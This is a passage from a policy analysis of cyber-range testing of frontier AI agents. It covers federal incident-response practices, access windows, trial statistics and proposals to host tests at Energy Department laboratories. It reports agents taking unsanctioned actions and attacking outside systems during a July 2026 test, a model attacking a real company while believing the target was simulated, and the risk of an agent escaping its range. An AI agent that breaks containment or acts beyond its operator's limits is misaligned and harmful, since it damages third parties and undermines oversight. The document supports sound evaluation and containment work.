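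### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Executive Gov reports that they draw partly on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. They apply to what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant action without instruction and compromises the limits that its operator has set. The summaries in the National Law Review (2026) and The Vanguard USA give these main points:

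1. Give agents only the access they need, on machines used once where possible, and let them connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway.
2. Hold drills, bring in outside auditors, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.
3. Define what each agent may do, and monitor the model, the surrounding software, the host computer and the network.
4. Test the monitors, and make sure that agents cannot interfere with them.
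5. Preserve evidence, including tamper-resistant logs and, where an investigation needs them, the model's weights.
6. Automatically shut down affected runs and pause similar agents.
7. Before restarting, confirm that the containment works and would have caught the incident.
8. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised.
9. Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA.
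10. Share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The definition leaves out some events that matter to a host. If an agent follows instructions planted by an outsider, the agencies count it as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. A TechRadar article criticizes this and the lack of advice for potential victims. The second criticism is fair, though under the eighth practice hosts should at least tell victims what happened. The Anthropic breaches are harder to classify. A model that attacks a real company because its operator said everything in reach was simulated may be following instructions.

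The fifth practice also conflicts with the developer's interest in security. Investigators want to keep the model and its records, while the RUSI experts recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the host has to rely on the developer to preserve the weights. An access agreement would have to settle who keeps what after an incident, and for how long.

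The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and may add a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways.

For range tests, the restriction on internet access is probably the most important of these measures and the one that reduces realism the most. Testers could still allow some of the downloads for which AISI opened the connection in July by approving specific addresses, and they can install many tools in advance. AISI's results on Zero Energy suggest that the loss of realism may be acceptable, since both Astra models took over that network with the internet off.

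## Whether a range trial fits into a short access window

Testers need time even when they have the right version of a model and a well-contained range, but a developer with a finished model wants to release it. Testers have to set up the agent, run it, read what it did and write a report. If the result is to affect the release, they have to do all of this within the access window.

### How long testers have had

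Developers and institutes rarely publish the length of an access window. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's 2025 model reports. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a footnote, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

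| Date | Case | Access before release | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | One week | What evaluators got |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One week or less | What evaluators got |
| 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | At least 20 business days | Minimum for most evaluations |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Voluntary maximum |
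| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None for UK AISI | What evaluators got |

The European minimum of twenty business days is four weeks, nearly as long as the American maximum. Developers that sign the European code commit to its minimum, while the American scheme is voluntary. Neither figure shows how long any tester has actually had. According to ITPro, Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI could not test before release.

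Range trials sometimes fit into a short access window. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 included range testing by UK AISI, so the institute must have finished the testing before the report came out. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. But the length of access in both cases is not public. AISI published range results for Sonnet 4.5, including five attempts at the full limit of 100 million tokens, without stating whether it made them during the short window or after release. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview gives the number of attempts but not the days of access or the hours per attempt. Judging what fits into a week or a month therefore requires estimating how long each part of a trial takes.

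### Why AISI relies on automated tests

Ghanem explained that AISI automated most of its hacking tests early on partly because access windows were short. Software can run and score hundreds of attempts at once, while a specialist can work closely with only one or two.

It did not automate everything. Models improve unevenly, and a new one may be good at something nobody has written a test for, so Ghanem wanted specialists to have some time to experiment with each model. In early 2025, specialists could also judge malware quality faster than any automatic grader his team had.

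AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three levels of testing. The lightest uses automated tests and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are surprising or worrying, AISI moves to a standard level of one to two weeks, in which staff tune the tests to the model and examine some successes and failures by hand. The most thorough level, which can take several weeks, adds full red-teaming by experts and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people.

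A one-week window is long enough for the lightest tests but perhaps not for writing the report on them. A range trial falls between the first two levels of the scheme, which AISI called a work in progress, because the agent runs automatically but staff have to read the transcripts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that good evaluations are taking longer to run while faster release cycles leave less time for them.

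### The parts of a trial

Extra computers shorten some parts of a trial much more than others.

| Part | Do parallel machines shorten it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model | No | A rehearsal with an older model |
| Tuning the agent | Partly | Advice from the developer |
| Running the attempts | Yes, but never below the length of the longest attempt | A faster model |
| Reading the transcripts | Very little | More readers and better search tools |
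| Repeating the test on a new checkpoint | Only after the checkpoint arrives | Advance notice from the developer |
| Clearing the report | No | A draft that reviewers have already approved |

Engineers first link the model to the agent software and confirm that the developer has switched off the agreed filters. A range run also needs a connection that stays up for hours or days. One of AISI's GPT-6 Astra runs on Zero Energy ended early because of an infrastructure fault.

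Tuning the agent means adjusting its instructions, tools and settings to get the best performance out of the model. Testers can try several versions at once, but they need each round's results to plan the next. If they skip tuning, they may mistake a badly configured agent for a weak model. AISI tunes on different tasks from those it scores, since tuning on the test itself would inflate the result. It also asks to talk to the developer's testers, who already know what works with the model.

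Testers with ten copies of a range can run ten attempts at once, but the copies don't make any single attempt faster, because the agent has to read the output of one command before it writes the next. Testers also can't replace one long attempt with several short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Three attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore all fail, even though together they would use as much computing as one attempt of 30 million.

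Extra machines produce more transcripts to review. AISI's staff manually check for cheating before they publish a capability result. The institute has released two tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect, but a person still has to do the checking. AISI describes Transect as a way to identify what to investigate closely and check an interpretation against the transcript. After agents attacked outsiders during its July 2026 test, AISI spent the following hours and days reviewing the runs and disabled internal access to its most capable models. An interruption like that could use up most of a one-week window.

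The developer may then deliver a new checkpoint. Testers need to repeat the attempts on it, because a later version of the same model can meaningfully change the estimates, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. Parallel machines shorten the second round, but testers still have to wait for the checkpoint and read a second set of transcripts.

The last step is writing the report. AISI's lightest tests take a few days, but the whole process takes one to two weeks, which suggests that checking and writing take at least as long as the tests. To save time, AISI writes and reviews its experiment plans and a draft report before it connects the model. The draft covers the background, the method and the kinds of claims AISI expects to make, so staff only have to settle the final settings and add the results.

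### How many attempts fit

A simple formula gives the number of attempts that testers can complete:

N = R × 24D / T

The number of attempts that fit into an access window is N = R × ⌊24D/T⌋, where R is the number of copies of the range running in parallel, D is the number of days available for running them, and T is the length of an attempt in hours. 24D/T is rounded down to a whole number before multiplying by R because a partial attempt is of little use.

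Published run lengths differ widely. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on simulated networks, stops every task after two hours. The median run on AISI's Zero Energy took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

The next table uses the formula to show how many copies of the range testers would need for each of these lengths, both for ten attempts, AISI's usual number, and for 42, which is explained below. It assumes that testers can run attempts for three days of a one-week window, because they need the other four for everything else, and for 20 days of a 30-day window.

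| Hours per attempt | Days of running | Attempts per copy | Copies for 10 attempts | Copies for 42 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| 15.4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 42.6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 42 |
| 2 | 20 | 240 | 1 | 1 |
| 15.4 | 20 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| 42.6 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 4 |

Even with the slower model, one copy of the range is enough for ten attempts in 20 days, but fitting them into three days takes ten copies, each with its own set of virtual machines on physical servers.

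These estimates are somewhat optimistic. Half of all runs take longer than the median, and testers need time to reset the range between attempts. The Zero Energy figures also come almost entirely from successful runs. An agent that fails may keep going until it reaches its token limit, so a weaker model could take longer than a stronger one.

AISI's failed July test gives a rough idea of its capacity. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), there were 122 attempts on two challenges, and the agents' unsanctioned activity took place on 25–28 July. If all the attempts took place on those four days, AISI completed about 30 a day, which at 15.4 hours each would mean about 20 copies running at once. The true number could be much lower, since some attempts may have started earlier or been much shorter. Still, the test suggests that AISI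 could easily run ten attempts in a few days.

Tokens are also affordable. At the median cost of a Zero Energy run, 42 attempts cost about $7,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $18,000 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that a run on one of the institute's separate hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, costs about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The institute notes that the total cost comes from running many tasks many times.

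Testers could fit in more attempts by shortening each one, but the results would be less accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a two-hour limit would have turned all twelve of its successes into failures. Token limits have a similar effect. AISI found that about 8% of its separate tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

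Harder ranges will probably need longer attempts. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly as the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. On that basis, a range that takes a person 200 hours, ten times as long as The Last Ones, would need five to ten times as many tokens, or at least 150 to 300 million. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller tasks in hacking and software engineering. Newer models may also work faster, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

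### What ten attempts can show

If a model completes a range in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible rates:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The calculation assumes attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The following intervals are calculated from published counts, and AISI did not report them.

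| Successes | Example | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 76–100% |

A model that fails all ten attempts may still be dangerous. If its true success rate is 10%, it will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker who can make more attempts will probably succeed eventually. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are more informative, because even the lower end of the confidence interval means that the model usually succeeds.

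The results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was better than the older one. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, they would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The evidence is stronger with Cooling Tower included, because the newer checkpoint completed it three times and the older one never did.

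To compare two models properly, testers need more attempts. Suppose that one model's true success rate is 30% and the other's is 60%, and that the testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of attempts per model is

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average, 45%. The result is about 42. With only ten attempts per model, the same approximation gives about a 26% chance of detecting the difference, so testers would miss a doubling of the success rate about three times out of four.

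Whether a trial fits therefore depends on what the testers want to know. To establish that a model can complete a range, they need one success and a transcript that rules out cheating. An institute with a finished range can often get both within a week. Measuring a moderate improvement over the previous model takes about four times AISI's usual number of attempts, which is realistic in 30 days but hard in one week unless the runs are short or the institute has many copies of the range. A release decision usually depends more on whether the model can complete the range, since developers and officials mainly need to know whether an attacker could do something new with it.

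### Whether the windows are too short

Charnock and colleagues argue that one to three weeks is often only long enough to find obvious weaknesses. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build agent software for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Their results may understate what the model can do, and a developer could release a dangerous model because of a reassuring but shallow test. The Congressional Research Service has the same worry about the American 30-day limit.

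The paper assumes a fixed number of testers, so a longer window always means more hours of expert work. But a government can also get more expert hours by hiring more people. Ten readers can get through a set of transcripts much faster than two. Extra staff help less when the work has to happen in order, for example when an agent needs 40 hours to finish or a developer has not yet delivered the final checkpoint. Part of the objection is therefore about staff and money rather than time.

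Building ranges in advance avoids having to design tests during the access window. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, longer than any of the windows above, but had the range ready when the Astra models arrived. This approach fails when a model is better than the builders expected. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so the range could not measure how much more the model could do, and even 30 days would not have been enough to build another of the same kind.

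Testers can also begin with an earlier checkpoint. This gives them more time to connect the model, tune the agent and find faults in the range before running a shorter confirmation test on the final version. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but it regards how similar the two versions must be as an open question. Developers already allow staged testing of safeguards. For example, Anthropic let CAISI and UK AISI try several versions of its jailbreak filters before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

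An early checkpoint's failure is weak evidence about the final model, as the first Mythos Preview results showed. A success is better evidence but still not conclusive, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test collection. AISI compared generations of models, and two checkpoints of one model are probably more alike. A long window doesn't remove the problem, because the developer may change the model considerably within 20 business days.

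If the main difficulty is the number of attempts, testing can continue after release. AISI could make its first ten attempts before the launch and another 32 afterwards if the developer kept the reduced-safeguard version available. The later results would help defenders and make comparisons with the next model more reliable. They would come too late for the original release decision, as eWeek argued about Mythos 5.1, but the developer of a closed model could still tighten its filters. Under the American order, a long partners' stage could leave time for more attempts before the public release.

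Counting completed steps gets more information out of each attempt. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. AISI recommends partial scores because they show how close a model is to a threshold and make a sudden jump less surprising. However, 32 steps are not equivalent to 32 separate tests, because an agent that gets stuck at step 16 never gets to try step 20. The method also needs a planned route with steps to count, and AISI's most realistic range, Zero Energy, doesn't have one.

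Better statistics can also free up some time. AISI's software optstop stops repeating a test when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and science knowledge, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. It would save much less in a range trial with ten attempts, because the result is still imprecise after the tenth. Optstop is more useful for the hundreds of separate tasks that compete with the range for staff and computers. AISI is also working on ways to predict from short runs how a model would do with a larger budget, which could help with long attempts if the predictions prove reliable.

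Finally, the developer can postpone the release. With three extra weeks, a tester with four copies of Zero Energy could make 44 attempts at GPT-6 Astra's typical speed. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. OpenAI made that decision itself after concluding that the model might have critical hacking abilities, but under the voluntary agreements a government tester can only ask for more time.

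## Proposals to make the Energy Department's laboratories a test site for frontier AI

CAISI has agreements with developers and the NSA has a classified benchmark, but neither has publicly shown that it tests frontier models on its own cyber range. Some members of Congress want the Energy Department, whose laboratories already contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, to do more of the testing. Four bills since 2024 would expand its role in different ways. The Senate bills are the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* and the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The House bill is the ATOMIC Act, which its sponsors describe in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

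| | Department of Energy AI Act | Risk Evaluation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Manchin, Murkowski | Hawley, Blumenthal | Young, Cantwell, Blackburn, Hickenlooper | Maloy, Jacobs |
| What the tests cover | Safety and security risks, including malware | Loss of control, weaponisation, deception, threats to infrastructure, liberties and jobs | Security, including autonomous hacking | Nuclear risks |
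| Which laboratory | At least eight centres, chosen by competition | None named | National laboratories "if necessary" | National laboratories, none named |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes | No | Yes, the largest ones |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year for five years | None | Laboratories charge for their work | Not in the sponsors' announcement |
| Penalties | None | At least $1 million a day | None | Not in the sponsors' announcement |
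| Outcome | Lapsed after committee approval | No vote by September 2026 | Sent to committee in February 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |

### The 2024 bill and its definitions

The *Department of Energy AI Act* was mainly a plan to build AI for the department's own work in science, energy and national security. As introduced by U.S. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, it authorised $12 billion over five years. Eight research centres would each get at least $30 million a year, which together is at least a tenth of the annual total. The bill set aside no specific sum for evaluating risks.

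The bill defined a testbed as "any platform, facility, or environment" for testing scientific theories and new technologies, and listed AI models among the things a testbed could assess. This definition was broad enough to cover both a cyber range and a wind tunnel, so the department could have built every testbed the bill asked for without letting a model attack a network. A separate risk programme dealt with cyber threats more directly. Under it, the Energy Secretary would have consulted the NSA, the Commerce Department and others, and listed dangers including AI's ability to help create malware. Developers would not have had to submit their models, since the department was only to seek partnerships with them.

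The bill defined "frontier AI" as the leading edge of AI research, including models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that wording would disqualify a model as soon as its developer finished it, because it would then be one of the existing models. The definition also covered any model with more than one trillion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

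A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability. Two checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters, yet the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better on Cooling Tower than the older one. A developer can also make a smaller model more capable by training it on more data, and some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Developers of closed models seldom publish the count, so officials would often have to ask for it.

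The Risk Evaluation Act instead covers systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb for this figure is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the 2025 bill covers it although it is half the size that the 2024 bill required. A model with 1.2 trillion parameters and 5 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so only the 2024 bill's number catches it.

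Training computation is the better measure, since it reflects both model size and the amount of training data. It still leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs, which can determine whether an agent finishes The Last Ones. It will also become outdated as developers learn to get more from the same amount of training. The 2025 bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. A threshold based on range results would measure hacking ability directly, but testers would need the model first, so they would probably still need a simple way to choose which models to test.

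In November 2024 the Senate energy committee approved an amended version that kept both definitions and added cyber threats to the dangers the department should research defences against. The bill went no further, and AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, lists it as defunct.

### A mandatory programme without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a seven-year evaluation programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and training details. Nobody could release a covered system, including an open-weight one, without complying.

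The bill requires developers to cooperate with the Energy Department before they can release a model, but it sets no standard that the model must meet. A developer whose model took over every network on a laboratory's range could still release it if the developer had supplied what the department asked for. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, updated every year. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for controlling superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can match or exceed people in most domains and might escape their control.

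Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into active regulation. "De facto regulatory scheme" is a fair description, because the department could delay a release with a request that the developer refused or couldn't meet quickly, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. The growth into active regulation is a prediction, though the bill does ask the department to recommend licensing requirements.

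The bill does not mention cyber ranges. It requires classified testing and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, but the passage on red teams is about jailbreaks, which test a model's robustness. Hacking would fall under the categories of threats to critical infrastructure and weaponization by foreign adversaries. Some of the other categories are too broad to measure. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify.

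The power to demand a model's weights goes beyond what a range test needs and adds to the risk of theft, though it would let a laboratory keep its range hidden from the developer. The 90-day timetable is harder to defend, because the British institute took five months to build Zero Energy. With so little time and no new money, the department would have to start with existing tests.

In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Blumenthal argues that companies have rushed unsafe products to market and that a federal body should watch for threats. Brad Carson of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for creating transparency and accountability. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed the referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action.

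The attacks by AI agents that summer gave the sponsors a new argument. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they wrote to congressional leaders in September to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the midterm elections, and President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax.

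### Voluntary testbeds and compulsory nuclear tests

The Future of AI Innovation Act comes closest to describing a range test. It would have NIST and the Energy Department jointly run a testbed programme. The programme could set up classified testbeds at the national laboratories and examine "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". The bill defines a testbed more narrowly than the 2024 definition does, because it requires testing to be rigorous, transparent and replicable. A range that testers can reset would meet this definition more easily than a live network.

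Developers could volunteer their models but would not have to disclose anything. The laboratories would charge NIST for their computers and experts, although the bill allows a waiver where the Commerce Department's missions call for one. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep the two departments from duplicating each other's work. One clause could undermine the arrangement because it allows only NIST and the company itself to access a company's confidential material. Read literally, it would keep laboratory staff from working with an unreleased model that a developer had marked as confidential, even at their own laboratory.

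The ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced on 27 July 2026, would make testing compulsory but on a narrower subject. Laboratories would test whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, gets around its guardrails, deceives people or acts unpredictably in high-stakes settings. According to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, would be responsible for the work. Deseret News (2026) reports that the tests would take place before public deployment and that the bill would formalise a team to evaluate AI risks.

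The bill covers companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, these companies would have to provide secure access and technical information. Spending is easier to audit than a parameter count, but it doesn't measure a model's capabilities. The bill would cover even the weakest model from a company above the threshold, but might miss a very capable one from a company below it. The sponsors' announcement does not cover attacks on computer networks.

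### Administration plans and spending

The Trump administration has put far more money into using AI at the laboratories than into testing it there. Its AI Action Plan gives the evaluation of Chinese frontier models to CAISI. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes a plan for the laboratories built around scientific data, computing and partnerships with AI companies. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law, provides $150 million through 2026, fifteen times what CAISI receives in a year, for laboratories to develop "transformational" AI models with industry.

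The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise deals mostly with AI for the department's own use, such as designing materials, running reactors and speeding up permits. Two passages come closer to outside testing. The department wants models of its own that can help assess the nuclear risks of "external proprietary models", and it has a testbed at Lawrence Livermore that checks AI for weaknesses before energy companies rely on it. Neither is a plan to measure how well a frontier model can hack.

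Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025). A week later, the NNSA asked industry for ideas on using AI in the agency's own operations. In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the mission across several agencies, and the Energy Department selected 278 projects, ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports.

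*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, reproduced by AGORA, already limits what some laboratories could do by restricting the NNSA's AI money to its nuclear security missions. The restriction also applies in later years and is now in the U.S. Code under *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*. NNSA laboratories may support national security AI programmes elsewhere if a body outside the Energy Department pays the full cost and the work does not interfere with their nuclear mission.

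Under the exception for outside customers, CAISI or the NSA could commission a hacking test at Livermore, Los Alamos or Sandia, the three NNSA laboratories. The exception would not apply to the Hawley–Blumenthal programme, because the bill puts it inside the Energy Department. The bill also provides no money. Congress could override the limit, but the bill does not address it. The limit would not block the ATOMIC Act's tests, because they serve a nuclear purpose.

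### Clearances, and the agencies that already have them

Supporters of a larger role for the laboratories can point to the labs' security clearances, weapons expertise, and computing and control-system equipment. A test built on secret knowledge of foreign hackers needs cleared staff and secure buildings, which the laboratories have. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require classified tests.

The NSA also has staff with security clearances, and CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. Clearances therefore make a laboratory a possible host, but they are not a reason to prefer it. A separate Energy Department programme could also leave developers answering similar questions from three agencies.

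Recent proposals have tended to give new powers to the Commerce Department. The Frontier Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent assessors, and would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

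A laboratory could still host tests for Commerce, as proposed in the Future of AI Innovation Act. But CAISI would have difficulty paying for them from its small budget, because the NNSA laboratories would have to charge it the full cost.

### Weapons expertise, and reliance on the companies

Maloy's argument for the ATOMIC Act is that the laboratories have the world's leading nuclear security experts. This is convincing for tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, because very few people outside the weapons programme know enough, or may lawfully see enough, to judge whether an answer would help a bomb-maker. But nuclear expertise is of little help in testing whether an agent can move through a corporate network, which requires experienced hackers.

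The laboratories also work closely with the companies whose models they would test. In August 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) reported that the NNSA and the laboratories were building a tool with Anthropic to detect when an AI system gives out dangerous nuclear knowledge. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS.

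Such partnerships help laboratory staff test the models by teaching them how the models work, but they also give a laboratory a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Compulsory testing would only partly remove this conflict of interest. The developer could no longer withhold an unreleased model from the testers, but the laboratory's scientists would still want its products and help. Separate testing staff, with a budget that doesn't depend on the partnerships, would reduce the conflict.

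### Computing, and the science that needs it

As of September 2025, the department operated the world's three fastest supercomputers. Hacking tests need much less computing power, and AISI has run them inexpensively on ordinary servers. Large computers would matter if the laboratory held the model's weights and had to run the model itself, perhaps in dozens of copies at once.

Scientists already want the laboratories' computers for simulations, nuclear weapons work and the Genesis Mission. Testing would interrupt this work at short notice, because developers decide when a model is ready. A laboratory could reserve a modest system for testing, but someone would have to pay for it, and only one of the four bills, from 2024, authorised a large sum. The computing argument is therefore the weakest of the four arguments for a range, though it is somewhat stronger for a classified test that keeps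 the model off its developer's servers.

### Control systems, and the risks of putting a range beside them

The laboratories' equipment is a better reason to choose them for hacking tests. The department's laboratories work on the electricity grid and other physical systems, and opening a real circuit breaker is stronger evidence of an agent's hacking ability than reaching a simulated controller. This advantage applies only to operational technology, since a laboratory has no obvious edge in copying a company's email servers and staff accounts.

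A CSIS essay raises a security objection to close partnerships between the laboratories and AI companies. Each new partner or cloud connection gives intruders another way in, and they will tend to choose the one with the weakest defences. The most secret nuclear systems are on closed networks, which can still be attacked, and the research systems around them are more open. If companies' unreleased models are kept in the same environment, a spy who comes for a model could also learn something about nuclear work. American officials might then mistake commercial theft for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and respond more forcefully than they otherwise would. The essay suggests that this danger could deter some attackers but also raises the risk of escalation.

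The essay is about scientific partnerships, which it supports if the partners take security seriously. Its argument applies only partly to testing. A test on a cyber range needs no shared scientific data and no cloud that dozens of institutions can enter, but it would bring in a version of an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

The containment failures of 2026 point to a danger that CSIS does not discuss. If an agent escaped its range at a nuclear weapons laboratory and attacked a foreign network, the target's government might trace the attack to that laboratory and mistake it for an American operation. A closed range with no internet connection, at a site away from nuclear weapons work, would lower both this risk and the risk of theft. This is a reason to run hacking tests at the laboratories outside the NNSA, although the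 need for nuclear expertise favours the three inside it.

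## What the national laboratories already run

Several national laboratories already test AI without waiting for Congress, but most of their projects reveal little about how well a frontier model can hack. The Energy Department uses the word "testbed" for very different facilities. Engineers use some to compare computer chips and others to attack an AI model and find its weaknesses. On at least one, they can also measure how useful a model would be to an attacker.

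### Computers for comparing chips

Seven laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, which mainly describes hardware. The machines range from a single processor to hundreds of linked computers. Researchers use them to find designs that run AI faster or with less electricity. Lawrence Livermore has a SambaNova system built to train models and answer prompts quickly, and Sandia has a board of 48 SpiNNaker2 chips, which imitate the behaviour of brain cells. An experiment on these machines can show that one chip runs a model faster than another, but not whether the model could break into a network. Such a machine could still meet even the relatively narrow definition of a testbed in the Future of AI Innovation Act, since the department describes its testbeds in the same terms as the Act.

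Laboratory teams also use the testbeds to red-team AI models, and the department works with other agencies on tests of risks that include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. This work could include measuring how well models can hack, but the department names no model and gives no results. Its page still uses CAISI's former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, so the description probably dates from before June 2025. Some testbeds are open to outside researchers, while others are only for joint projects with agencies, universities or companies. The department also has systems for classified data, which a secret hacking test would need.

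### Projects that treat the model as a target

CESER, the Energy Department's office for energy cybersecurity and emergency response, launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed with Lawrence Livermore in April 2026. Users test a model's robustness by uploading it, attacking it in various ways and measuring how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract private information. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results also show how the model is likely to perform after a failure or compromise. An electricity company choosing between two forecasting models could run the same attacks on both and measure how much more robust one was than the other.

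FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories and research organisations can use Mjölnir. Users can upload a model only if they own it or can download it, so an electricity company that pays to use Claude or GPT over the internet has no model to upload. Unless Mjölnir also accepts remote connections, it can't test most of the models that interest CAISI and the NSA.

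Sandia's STAISYS project (Scaled Testing for AI Systems) builds AI into emulated energy systems and then simulates attacks on them. Its researchers plan to estimate how much damage each kind of attack does and how uncertain those estimates are. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* lists STAISYS as one of four projects that CESER funds at Sandia. The other three develop AI tools for defenders. C2E2, an existing Sandia project that detects and locates threats to the grid, also develops such tools, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026).

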